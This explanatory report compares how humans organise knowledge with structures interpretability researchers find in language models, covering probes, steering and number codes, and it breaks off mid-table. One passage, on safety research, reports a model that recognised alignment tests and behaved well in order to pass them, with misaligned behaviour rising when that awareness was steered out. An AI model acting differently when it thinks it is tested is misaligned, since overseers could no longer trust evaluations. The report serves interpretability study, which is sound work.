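# How human reasoning organises its representations, and whether AI safety researchers should care

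## What it means for a representation to be organised

Psychologists explain much of human reasoning by how people arrange what they know, such as by rank, cause and effect, order in time or position in space. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained AI models, have found similar-looking arrangements in the numbers that language models compute while they process text. Days of the week can form a ring, cities a rough map, and years a line. The likeness has prompted comparisons between minds and models. Some of these comparisons matter for AI safety, because checking an AI system's reasoning requires knowing what its internal states stand for.

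A representation is an internal state, in a brain or an artificial network, that carries information about something and can guide what the system does. For example, a cook's memory that the oven runs hot carries information about the oven and leads the cook to turn the dial down. Philosophers dispute the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines a mental representation as a mental item with semantic properties, such as a meaning or a truth-condition. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, objects that neither truth nor structural likeness makes something a representation, and that nearly anything can represent anything if it serves some purpose of its user well enough. The definition used here is compatible with much of both views. It is also useful to experimenters, who can test whether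 the information is there and whether the system acts on it.

### Four ways to arrange the same facts

Someone planning a dinner of soup, a roast and a lemon tart can rank the dishes by how long they take, with the roast longest, then the tart, then the soup. A ranking supports a simple kind of inference. If the roast takes longer than the tart, and the tart takes longer than the soup, then the roast must take longer than the soup, so the planner doesn't have to compare those two directly.

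The planner can also connect the facts by cause and effect. A crowded oven heats poorly, so the roast cooks slowly, so dinner starts late. Someone who knows this chain can work out what would change if the tart were baked the night before. Arranging the jobs by time gives a schedule, which shows what to do at five o'clock but not what causes what. The tart comes out before the soup goes on the hob, for example, but has no effect on the soup. Arranging the dishes and guests by space settles which dish goes on which shelf and who sits next to whom. The roast's two-hour cooking time belongs in the ranking, the causal chain and the schedule, and leads to a different conclusion in each.

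This fourfold list comes from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper draws 28 "cognitive elements" from older research and uses them to label written reasoning by people and by language models. Seven of the 28 concern representations. Three describe how pieces of knowledge connect in a sequence, a hierarchy or a network. The other four, grouped as "conceptual organization", are ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial. In the paper's running example, a child building a LEGO spaceship can rank wing designs from most to least stable, but the ranking does not explain why a wing collapsed. Knowing that weak reinforcement causes instability explains the collapse and suggests a repair.

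Kargupta and colleagues cite a classic work for each of the four, and these works have rather different subjects. For ordinal organisation they cite Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which is about the numbers that scientists assign to things. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, ranks things, and the numbers on it can change freely as long as the order stays the same. The three dishes could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 50 and 51. Measuring how far apart they are requires what Stevens called an interval scale. Stevens did not claim that minds store information in ranks, but his distinction is still useful for reading networks, because states that lie along a line may represent only order or both order and spacing.

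The work cited for temporal organisation studies the mind much more directly. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus described learning groups of six lists, each of 16 syllables, and relearning them a day later in the same order or a changed one. Relearning a group in its old order took about 420 seconds less than learning it the first time. When the new order skipped one syllable at each step, so that the third syllable followed the first, Ebbinghaus still saved 152 seconds. Skipping two, three and seven syllables saved 94, 78 and 42 seconds, and randomly shuffling all but the first and last syllables saved only 12. His memory had evidently linked each syllable to several later ones, with weaker links to those further away. Ebbinghaus was the only subject, and the experiment tested the effect of the order in which he met the syllables, which is different from knowing which of two historical events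 came first.

For causal organisation, the taxonomy cites Fritz Heider's 1958 work on how ordinary people explain one another's behaviour. For spatial organisation, it cites Edward Tolman's 1948 proposal that rats find their way with cognitive maps, which are internal layouts of their surroundings. The four types come from four literatures with different aims, so they are not evidence that the mind has exactly four schemes for arranging facts. They also overlap. Kargupta and colleagues give the flow of historical events as an example of sequential organisation, but it would fit temporal organisation at least as well. The list is useful as a vocabulary, and it matters little whether it is complete.

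### Mental models and the language of thought

One influential account of the form that organised representations take in the head goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought works by modelling. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train translates the situation into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge. Craik saw the same steps in Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of various frequencies to give the height of the tide. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it shares a "relation-structure" with the tide, by which Craik meant that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. He also pointed out that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere,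 because its properties never match its target's exactly.

Philip Johnson-Laird later built a theory of reasoning on a stricter notion of likeness. In *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), he proposes that people who read a description form a mental model of each possibility it allows, and draw the conclusions that hold in those models. The models are as iconic as possible, meaning that their structure corresponds to that of the situation.

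One of Johnson-Laird's examples concerns five objects. Two premises put A to the left of B and B to the left of C, and two more put D in front of A and E in front of C. Where is D in relation to E? A reasoner with a mental model has something like this layout:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | | E |

The layout shows that D is to the left of E, which no premise stated. A reasoner who relied on formal rules would first have to derive that A is to the left of C, then apply further rules about two dimensions. If E is in front of B instead, the first derivation is unnecessary, so a theory of formal rules predicts that the problem will be easier. The model theory predicts no change, because each description fits a single layout. Experiments found no reliable difference. Problems did become much harder when the description fitted two layouts, as expected if people have to keep both in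 mind.

The number of possibilities also affects how well people solve non-spatial problems. Johnson-Laird reports that Princeton students drew about 75% correct conclusions from pairs of "either … or" statements that left two possibilities open, and fewer than 30% from similar pairs that left five. Results like these are good evidence against some versions of the formal-rule theory. But they are indirect evidence about the form of the representation, because they measure how hard people find a problem and which mistakes they make. A more sophisticated set of rules might produce the same pattern.

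Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, stress how far the theory has moved from Craik. On their reading, Craik's models needed only to give the right outputs for the right inputs, and Craik thought that people reasoned with verbal rules. A neural network that predicted the tides perfectly would be a model in this sense, but to be one in Johnson-Laird's sense it would also need internal parts whose relations match those of the things it predicts.

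The main rival view is that thought is structured like a language. Jerry Fodor revived this old idea in a 1975 book. People, on this view, think in a mental language, often called Mentalese, in which the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they combine. A thinker who holds the mental sentences "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" can transform them into "Moby Dick is a mammal". In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum list six properties that such a format tends to have. One is that its parts are separable, so deleting "square" from "pink square object" leaves "pink" intact. Another is that roles are independent of what fills them, so "John" is the same symbol whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

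The view's great strength is that it accounts for logical thought. The dinner planner can think that if the tart is not ready by six, either the roast will have to wait or everyone will eat late. A floor plan or seating chart cannot express that thought because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the negation of a map is not a map. Mental-model theorists respond by allowing a model to contain a symbol for "not", which concedes that models are not entirely iconic. The two camps have moved closer together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that maps, images and mental models exist alongside the language of thought, and *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* describes mental model theory as holding that people first encode the premises as propositions and then build the model from them.

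An AI system whose internal arrangement is orderly could therefore still have language-like representations, just as a person with a sense of direction can still think in sentences. Proponents of mental models make a bolder claim in *What are mental models?*, that network representations, deep or shallow, cannot represent negation or disjunction. Current language models routinely handle "not" and "or" in what they write, so this claim is hard to defend unless it is only about the form of their internal states.

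### Organised families and structural representations

Researchers who describe the states inside a network as organised may mean either of two things, which the philosopher Nicholas Shea has distinguished. His paper *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure* (2023) starts with an example that has no organisation, Paul Revere's lanterns, where one lantern meant the British army was coming by land and two meant it was coming by sea. Two lanterns did not signal more of anything than one did. If the brightness of a single lantern had instead signalled the size of the army, similar signals would have stood for similar armies, and one rule would have covered them all. Shea calls such a set of signals an organised family, a term he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith.

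The colours of a bath thermometer that turns from blue to red as the water warms also form an organised family, because similar colours stand for similar temperatures. But the thermometer shows only one colour at a time, and that colour has no parts that stand for anything. The difference between today's orange and yesterday's red plays no role in how the thermometer works or how anybody reads it.

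On a map, by contrast, many points are present together, and the distance between two of them represents the distance between two towns. Shea reserves the term structural representation for cases like this, in which a relation among the representing states itself represents a relation among the things represented. Whether a representation is structural can depend as much on how it is used as on how it looks. If a nurse plots a patient's temperature on a chart and reads the gap between two dots as the change since morning, the relation between the readings carries information that a single thermometer reading does not.

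Honeybee dances are an organised family of representations, but they don't form a map. A returning bee waggles more when the nectar is farther away, but bees never compare two dances, so they don't use the relation between one dance and another. Shea contrasts this with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. While the animal plans a route, one place cell can activate another, and its doing so represents that the two spots are close together. *Episodic representation* classes the mental models of the previous debate as structural representations, which puts them with the map and the place cells.

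An organised family is useful even without that further step. The bees' rule extends to distances that no ancestor danced about, and a small error in the signal causes only a small error in the flight. These merits were already known, and Shea adds that organised families make computation easy. If the firing rates of two neurons stand for two quantities, a third neuron that sums the rates also gives the sum of the quantities.

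Shea judges that the states of artificial networks are typically organised in this way, but adds that similarity between states counts only where later processing responds to it. Suppose that a network's later stages sort its internal states into ten regions and respond only to which region a state falls in. Differences within a region then have no effect on later processing, even if a researcher's plot shows the states in order of size.

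### Levels of analysis

Brains and computer programs are made of such different materials that comparing them requires some account of what they could have in common. The usual framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can study anything that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves. A cash register solves addition, which is why the order of the items doesn't change the bill. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that solve the problem, such as decimal digits and carrying. The implementation level concerns the gears or circuits that perform the procedure.

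*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. An early finding with GPT-4 illustrates the computational level. The model counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters but 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text and training rewards probable text. Accounts of human reasoning by rank, cause, time and space belong to the algorithmic level. The paper places most direct measurements of a network's internal states at the implementation level, so a further argument is needed to get from a ring or a line in those measurements to any claim about how the model reasons.

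### How a language model turns text into activations

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training sets the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which normally stay fixed while the model runs. Given the text "The roast goes in at", the model splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, typically thousands long, for each token.

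These lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main steps. The attention step lets each position take in information from earlier positions, so the list at "in" can come to reflect that a roast is what goes in. The feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the list it received, so information can build up from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token, perhaps "five", adds it to the text and starts again.

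An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Before the first layer, the word "tart" has the same numbers wherever it appears, apart from any information about its position. A few layers later, its activation in "a tart reply" differs from its activation in "a lemon tart", because attention has added information from the neighbouring words.

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Researchers can therefore ask which concepts lie close together and in what direction one lies from another. The pattern of these distances and directions is called the representational geometry. When the values of one concept, such as the hours of the day, lie along a curve or surface, researchers call that curve or surface a manifold.

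### Probes, interventions and steering

Nobody can tell what an activation represents by looking at its thousands of numbers, so researchers train probes, which are simple models that predict a property of an input from its activations. They fit a probe on activations from inputs whose property they already know, then test it on new inputs.

In an invented example, each activation of a toy language model contains only two numbers, *a* and *b*. A researcher wants to know whether the activation at a dish's name encodes its cooking time, so they fit a probe to the first three dishes.

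| Dish | Activation (*a*, *b*) | True time in minutes | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | (1, 1) | 20 | 20 |
| Omelette | (1, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| Lasagne | (3, 2) | 50 | 50 |
| Stew (kept aside for the test) | (6, 1.5) | 120 | 115 |

Rice and omelette differ only in *b*: one unit more goes with 10 minutes less. Omelette and lasagne differ only in *a*: two units more go with 40 minutes more, or 20 minutes per unit. Adding a constant of 10 makes the numbers come out right, which gives the formula

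time = 20*a* − 10*b* + 10.

The perfect score on the first three dishes is not evidence, because the formula has three adjustable numbers and could have fitted almost any three cooking times. The reading of 115 minutes for the stew is some evidence, because the stew was not used to fit the formula. Real probes have the same problem on a larger scale, since a probe on an activation with thousands of numbers has thousands of weights to adjust. Researchers therefore use many examples, limit the size of the weights, and check that the same procedure fails when they attach the properties to the wrong inputs.

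Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract, not that the model uses it. Reading information out of a system in this way is called decoding. A cook can judge an oven's temperature by touching the door, but the thermostat does not rely on the door's warmth. A decoded cooking time may likewise be a by-product that nothing inside the model relies on. Shea gives a neural example in which two neurons fire in close synchrony, but the synchrony has no effect unless some later process can detect it.

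To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene on an activation, which means they change it and check whether the model's later behaviour changes as predicted. In activation patching, one of the techniques Ku and colleagues list, the experimenter records an activation while the model processes one input and inserts it while the model processes another. If the activation for "stew" replaces the one for "omelette" and the model then recommends two hours on the stove, something in that activation influenced the answer. It may not have been the cooking time, because the activation also carries other things the model has computed about stews.

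Steering is more selective. It moves an activation towards another value of a concept to change the output. In the toy model, adding 2 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b* moves the omelette's activation from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and raises the probe's reading from 10 minutes to 60. The experimenter then asks the model how long an omelette takes. An answer of about an hour is evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found. If the answer is still ten minutes, the probe may have found a direction the model does not use.

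A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will disturb what it writes. A convincing experiment therefore compares the chosen direction with random ones of the same length, and checks that the answer shifts by roughly the predicted amount while the model's other behaviour stays intact. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the cooking time at another position, or an earlier layer may have passed the information on before the intervention.

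## Why safety researchers might care, and how to test an analogy

The researcher who steered the omelette's activation already suspected that the model encoded cooking times, and used that suspicion to choose which probe to fit and which direction to steer in. Researchers studying a real model often start without such a suspicion, and choosing what to look for is a large part of their work. The main case for bringing psychology into AI safety is that accounts of human reasoning might help with this choice.

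### From behaviour to hypotheses

Safety researchers want to know what a model has learned, what its goals are and how it will act in untested situations. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives three examples in *The Urgency of Interpretability* of what a developer needs to know: whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether training has given it a tendency to deceive people, and which of a huge number of possible trick prompts would get past its filters.

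Behaviour is poor evidence on some of these points. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing alignment tests. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a steering direction for this awareness by contrasting two prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. So the perfect score had not shown that the model would behave well outside tests. The 8% is uncertain too, because some of the increase may have been a side effect of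 the steering.

Psychologists once had a similar argument about behaviour. In the 1950s the dominant school, behaviourism, tried to explain what people do through stimulus and response alone. It could not explain how people learn language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and in the 1960s many psychologists turned to mental representations instead. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) argues that most research on deep learning still makes the behaviourist assumption, and that tools for reading networks have made it possible for the field to turn to representations too.

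Researchers who open up a model still have to decide what to look for. Davies and Khakzar point out that there is no generally accepted way to choose which neurons to study. Even choosing a probe requires guessing the form of the representation, since a linear probe can find only what the model encodes linearly. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a ring, and a researcher numbers them from 1 to 7 and looks for a direction along which the numbers increase. Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the ring but at opposite ends of the numbering, so the probe fits poorly, and the researcher may conclude that the model does not represent the order of the days. A researcher who had considered that people treat the week as a cycle might have looked for a ring instead.

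The last premise, that psychology can supply good guesses, is the weakest. The argument for it is that language models learn from text by people who constantly rank, date, locate and explain things, and a model that tracks the same relations should predict that text better. But those relations exist in the world and in the text as well as in people's heads. A network could therefore encode them without otherwise resembling a mind, and a researcher could guess them from a calendar or an atlas without using psychology.

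### What psychology might offer

At a minimum, safety researchers can hope that psychology will suggest what to look for in AI systems. Even a mistaken theory of human reasoning can do this, because it only has to prompt a search that finds something.

A second hope is that psychology could put a model's knowledge into human terms. Learning that a model treats two suppliers as very different in reliability is more useful to an overseer than a list of coordinates. *Position* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, goes further and calls for AI systems that reason like their users and report that reasoning faithfully, which it calls cognitive alignment. In its survey data, many users considered this "essential" where an AI's rationale mattered to them. The paper answers the objection that such systems would be less accurate by arguing that people can report how they reason, and that training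 on these reports might eventually make the systems more accurate. That remains a hope, and the paper recommends starting with narrow uses.

Building a system to reason like a person is also a different task from describing a system that may not reason like one. If a model does not organise its knowledge as people do, a description in human terms will be easy to follow but wrong, and an overseer might be better off with an accurate description that is hard to follow.

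Psychology might also help researchers choose how to steer. If the values of a concept lie along a curve, a straight step can push an activation off the curve into a region the model doesn't normally use, so it would help to know the shape in advance.

The most ambitious hope is that theories of human reasoning could predict how models fail. For example, a model that keeps only the order of some chemicals by toxicity, and not their spacing (a distinction drawn by Stevens), could reliably tell which of two is more toxic but badly misjudge how much more. A safety team that expected this would test for that error before release. But the theory would have to fit the model closely enough that the model fails where the theory predicts. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that models able to solve expert-level problems also fail in unintuitive ways. Theories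 of human error may be little help in predicting those failures.

### Proposals since 2024

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of about a hundred pages, is the broadest attempt to bring the study of minds into AI safety. Its seven proposals range from simulating whole brains to working out what brains optimise. One is to train AI systems on recordings of brain activity so that their representations become more like human ones. This would change a model, not just help people interpret it. Only one of the seven proposals is about interpretability.

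Mineault and colleagues list many parallels between the methods of neuroscience and AI interpretability, such as decoding stimuli from brain activity and fitting probes to AI systems. They also acknowledge that many of neuroscience's tools exist to cope with noisy recordings of a small part of the brain, whereas an AI researcher can measure every activation exactly. Other tools suit systems whose activity loops back on itself over time, and many popular AI systems do not work this way. Mineault and colleagues accept that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed much of what they could learn from neuroscience, and think that the influence of AI on neuroscience is underexplored.

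In Britain, most of the effort has gone into studying people. The UK government has launched the Alignment Project, a fund with grants of up to £1 million for researchers in fields that include cognitive science. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the government's AI Security Institute, is mainly about the mistakes of human supervisors. Its questions include whether a model would learn better from human ratings if developers gave more weight to confident raters, and whether auditors can stay alert when nearly everything they check is fine. The question closest to the inside of a model is whether interpretability tools could give judges signals of trustworthiness like those that people pick up from an expert's tone.

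Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, who organised a 2026 workshop, complain in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that cognitive science has had only a limited role in shaping frontier AI. They ask what AI systems should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how AI changes people's values and what human feedback measures. These are good questions for psychologists, but none depends on whether a model's representations are organised like a person's.

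### What the sceptics say

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject an earlier step in the argument. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to specific neurons and circuits. They see today's models as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation people can grasp might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. The paragraph will leave out rare cases, where the danger often lies.

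They also cite a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds when researchers tried another dataset. After months of work on a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

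All this is a good reason not to expect a complete explanation of a large model, but a weaker reason to ignore how representations are organised. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, and researchers find rings and lines at that same level. Their point about rare cases still applies to these arrangements, which may hold for common inputs but not for unusual ones.

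Others defend mechanistic interpretability directly. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that safety requires understanding whole systems and that explaining them piece by piece has failed to provide this, but they see mechanistic work as the remedy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott call much the same idea an assumption, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reply mostly restates the disagreement.

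Practical results are more persuasive. The DeepMind team no longer aims for near-complete reverse-engineering and describes its progress towards it as disappointing. But the Sonnet 4.5 case, which came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, shows that a very incomplete understanding can help repair a broken safety test. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he hopes to identify 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and to fill the gaps with other methods.

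Andrew Lampinen, who moved from cognitive science into AI research, raises a different objection. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, he writes that the field's techniques have usually been more useful to him than its findings about natural intelligence. He means techniques such as careful experiments, controlling for alternative explanations and reducing a phenomenon to its essentials. In one of his examples, Stephanie Chan studied why language models can learn a new category from a few examples in a prompt. She trained models on artificial data and found that two properties of ordinary language were enough to produce the ability: most words are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. She needed facts about language and good experimental design, but no theory of how people learn categories.

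Lampinen's own work is a partial reply. Explanations are important in human learning, so he tested whether they also help AI agents. Agents that had to predict explanations as well as earn rewards learned tasks that were very hard to learn from rewards alone. Predicting true but irrelevant statements did not help. A finding about people thus suggested a useful experiment, but it was a broad finding about behaviour, and the experiment concerned training. The result gives little reason to expect that detailed theories of mental representation will describe what is inside a network.

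Like the theory of mental models, those theories also rest largely on evidence from behaviour. According to a study quoted by Downes (2026), this is a problem for psychology, because psychologists have long inferred mental representations from behaviour alone, and language models now reproduce much of that behaviour, sometimes by different means. A theory that explains people's mistakes may therefore be wrong about their representations, and a network that makes the same mistakes may use different representations from people.

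Finally, researchers may not need hypotheses from anyone. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of components, which people or other models then label. Anthropic used the method to find more than 30 million components in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. In the DeepMind team's experience, sparse autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model knows about a given person or thing. The team found that researchers who already have a clear target do better to build a dataset for it.

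A list of components doesn't show how they are arranged, so someone still has to think to look for a ring. The method also has a more serious weakness.

### Why searches favour simple features

Methods that search without a hypothesis tend to find whatever makes the activations vary most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a case in which this goes wrong. The researchers trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular entry was one or zero, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. For example, 1, 0, 1 and 1 sum to 3, which is odd, and changing any one of them changes the answer. The two answers were statistically independent and equally important to the task, and the trained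 network gave both correctly on lists it had never seen.

The researchers then examined the layer just before the output and measured how much of the variation in its activations each answer explained. The easy answer explained over 50% and the hard one around 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

A toy layer with two numbers, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen even when the hard answer is just as useful. The number *a* is 0 or 10 depending on the easy answer, *b* is 0 or 1 depending on the hard one, and all four combinations are equally common. The variance of *a* is 25 and that of *b* is 0.25, so the easy answer explains 25/25.25, or about 99%, of the total. The next layer can read *b* just as reliably as *a*, simply by giving *b* a larger weight.

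The network used both signals. When the researchers shifted activations along the direction for one answer, they could flip that answer for every list without changing the other. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller shift, as one would expect from a weaker signal.

Anyone who looked only at the strongest patterns would have missed the hard answer. Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify activations, finds the directions along which they vary most. A plot of the top two directions showed two clusters, which corresponded to the easy answer and revealed nothing about the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but could only guess at the hard one, which required at least four. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their training rewards them for rebuilding the strongest signals.

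The gap arises partly because the network learns easy features first. Training it on the hard answer beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two things is true as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. When the researchers trained the hard answer first and also counted every pattern in its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

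Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in half. The researchers found similar biases in small transformers, but there were exceptions. One kind of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it learned colour first.

These were small networks with artificial tasks, so the figures of 50% and 5% do not carry over to large language models. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues examined 10,000 features of a network trained on ordinary photographs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann describe the results as showing that simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex ones still played a part. So in a realistic network, the strongest signals may be a reasonable guide to the features that matter most, but miss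 some of the others that play a part.

These results partly support the argument about psychology and partly weaken it. If a search of the activations misses weak signals, researchers need another source of hypotheses, and psychology is one. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues note that some important features may be hard to detect unless researchers already know what to look for. But they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies whatever is easiest to detect. Researchers may keep finding lines and rings partly because their methods favour simple shapes. Interventions don't remove the problem, since researchers usually intervene on features that the same methods found.

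The bias also distorts comparisons between two systems. Researchers often compare a brain with a model by checking whether both treat the same inputs as similar. By this measure, two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, had already found that networks trained on an easy and a hard feature most resembled networks that used the easy one alone. A close match between a brain and a model may therefore reflect only the easy features they share.

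### Four tests for an analogy

No agreed standard exists for deciding whether a psychological account is a good analogy for something inside a network, so the four tests applied to every case here were devised for this report. The tests of presence and use follow a working definition adopted by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, which says that a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if changing the pattern alters behaviour in the expected way. The tests of prediction and added value concern what psychology contributes.

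Suppose an AI agent handles requests in an office, and researchers suspect it represents the staff in order of rank, as people do.

The test of presence is whether researchers find more of the structure in the agent than a simple baseline would show. For example, a probe might read each person's rank from the activations at their job title. But "director" and "trainee" appear near different words in ordinary text, so the researchers should try the same probe on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers learned only from its neighbours in text. If the probe does equally well there, the researchers have learned something about English but little about how the agent reasons.

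Researchers can test whether an agent uses a structure by intervening on it and checking whether behaviour changes as the structure implies. For example, if an agent ranks staff by seniority, moving its activation for a trainee up to the level of a director should lead it to put the trainee's requests ahead of a manager's, without changing which department it thinks the trainee works in. If the agent just becomes erratic, the ranking has failed the test.

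To pass the test of prediction, the psychological account must predict an error or a generalisation before anyone looks for it. If people confuse neighbouring positions in a ranking more often than positions at opposite ends, the agent should confuse a manager with a deputy more often than a director with a trainee. The DeepMind team also recommends falsifiable predictions as a check on whether researchers have understood a model, but the requirement here is stricter because the prediction must come from the psychology. A prediction that the agent will rank Ana above Carl, given that Ana outranks Ben and Ben outranks Carl, would not count for much, since it also follows from elementary logic.

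Added value is the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether the finding would have been harder to reach without psychology. The history of the discovery usually gives some evidence. Psychological work may have suggested the search, or a control that others had overlooked. But another team may have found the same structure from unlabelled activations or from the mathematics of the task. The office ranking could pass the tests of presence and use but fail this one. A safety team would want to know about it, but anyone who had seen the company's organisation chart could have suggested looking for it.

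## The mental number line and number codes in language models

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people represent numbers, the longest ranking most people know. Many have concluded that people place numbers along a mental line, with neighbours such as 8 and 9 close together. Language models represent numbers in order too, but they also arrange them on circles based on their decimal digits.

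### Evidence from reaction times

In 1967 the psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer showed people two digits side by side and asked them to press the key on the side of the larger one. People answered more slowly when the digits were closer in value, so 1 and 2 took longer than 1 and 9. This distance effect makes sense if people turn each digit into a rough quantity and then compare the quantities, as they would compare the lengths of two sticks. It would be odd if they looked up memorised facts, because "2 is larger than 1" should be no harder to recall than "9 is larger than 1".

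John Parkman reported a related size effect in 1971. When the distance between two numbers is the same, people compare small numbers faster than large ones, such as 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. The usual explanation is that the mental line is compressed, with larger numbers closer together. On a logarithmic line, for example, the gap between 1 and 2 is log 2, or about 0.69, while the gap between 8 and 9 is log(9/8), or about 0.12. Distance on such a line depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2.

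The mental number line also changes with age and education. According to *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025), the distance and size effects sharpen as children get older. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that schooling makes people space numbers more evenly, although the spacing remains logarithmic when they estimate or deal with large numbers.

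Reaction times cannot show how the mental number line is spaced. If people spaced numbers evenly but placed the larger ones less precisely, 8 and 9 would still be harder to tell apart than 1 and 2.

### Left, right and reading direction

The best-known evidence that the line has a direction comes from Stanislas Dehaene, Serge Bossini and Pascal Giraux, who in 1993 asked people to judge whether a digit was odd or even. People pressed one key for odd and another for even, and swapped the keys halfway through. Although the size of the digit was irrelevant to the task, people responded faster to small digits with the left key and to large digits with the right, typically by a few hundredths of a second. The effect depended on how large a digit was relative to the others in the experiment. People responded to 4 and 5 faster with the right key when the digits ranged from 0 to 5, and faster with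 the left key when they ranged from 4 to 9.

Dehaene and colleagues suspected that people linked small numbers with the left because they read from left to right. They tested Iranians living in France, who had first learned to read from right to left, and found no clear link on average, though those who had been in France longer were more likely to show it. In 2009 Shaki, Fischer and Petrusic compared three groups. Canadians, who read words and numbers from left to right, linked small numbers with the left. Palestinians, who read both from right to left, linked them with the right. Israelis, who read Hebrew from right to left but numbers from left to right, showed no reliable link.

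Other researchers think biology contributes. Rugani and colleagues reported in 2015 that three-day-old chicks trained on a panel with five shapes tended to walk left when two new panels each showed two shapes, and right when each showed eight. But people may differ from chicks. In 2021, Pitt and colleagues found that adults with little schooling among the Tsimane', an indigenous people in Bolivia, lined up numbers in order but in either direction. Culture evidently has a large influence on the direction people use.

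The dispute matters little for a comparison with language models, because a line through activation space has no left or right end. The order and spacing of the numbers are the features worth looking for in a model.

### Adding 8 and 5 on four circles

A circle can represent a number the way a clock face represents an hour. On a circle with period 10, adding one turns the hand by 36 degrees, so the hand returns to its starting point after ten steps. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 therefore share a position, which represents their last digit. A circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5. On a circle with period 100, adding one turns the hand by only 3.6 degrees, so every number from 0 to 99 has its own position.

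To add two numbers in this code, a system adds their angles on each circle and drops any full turns. For 8 + 5, the result is:

| Period | Angle for 8 | Angle for 5 | Sum, less full turns | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
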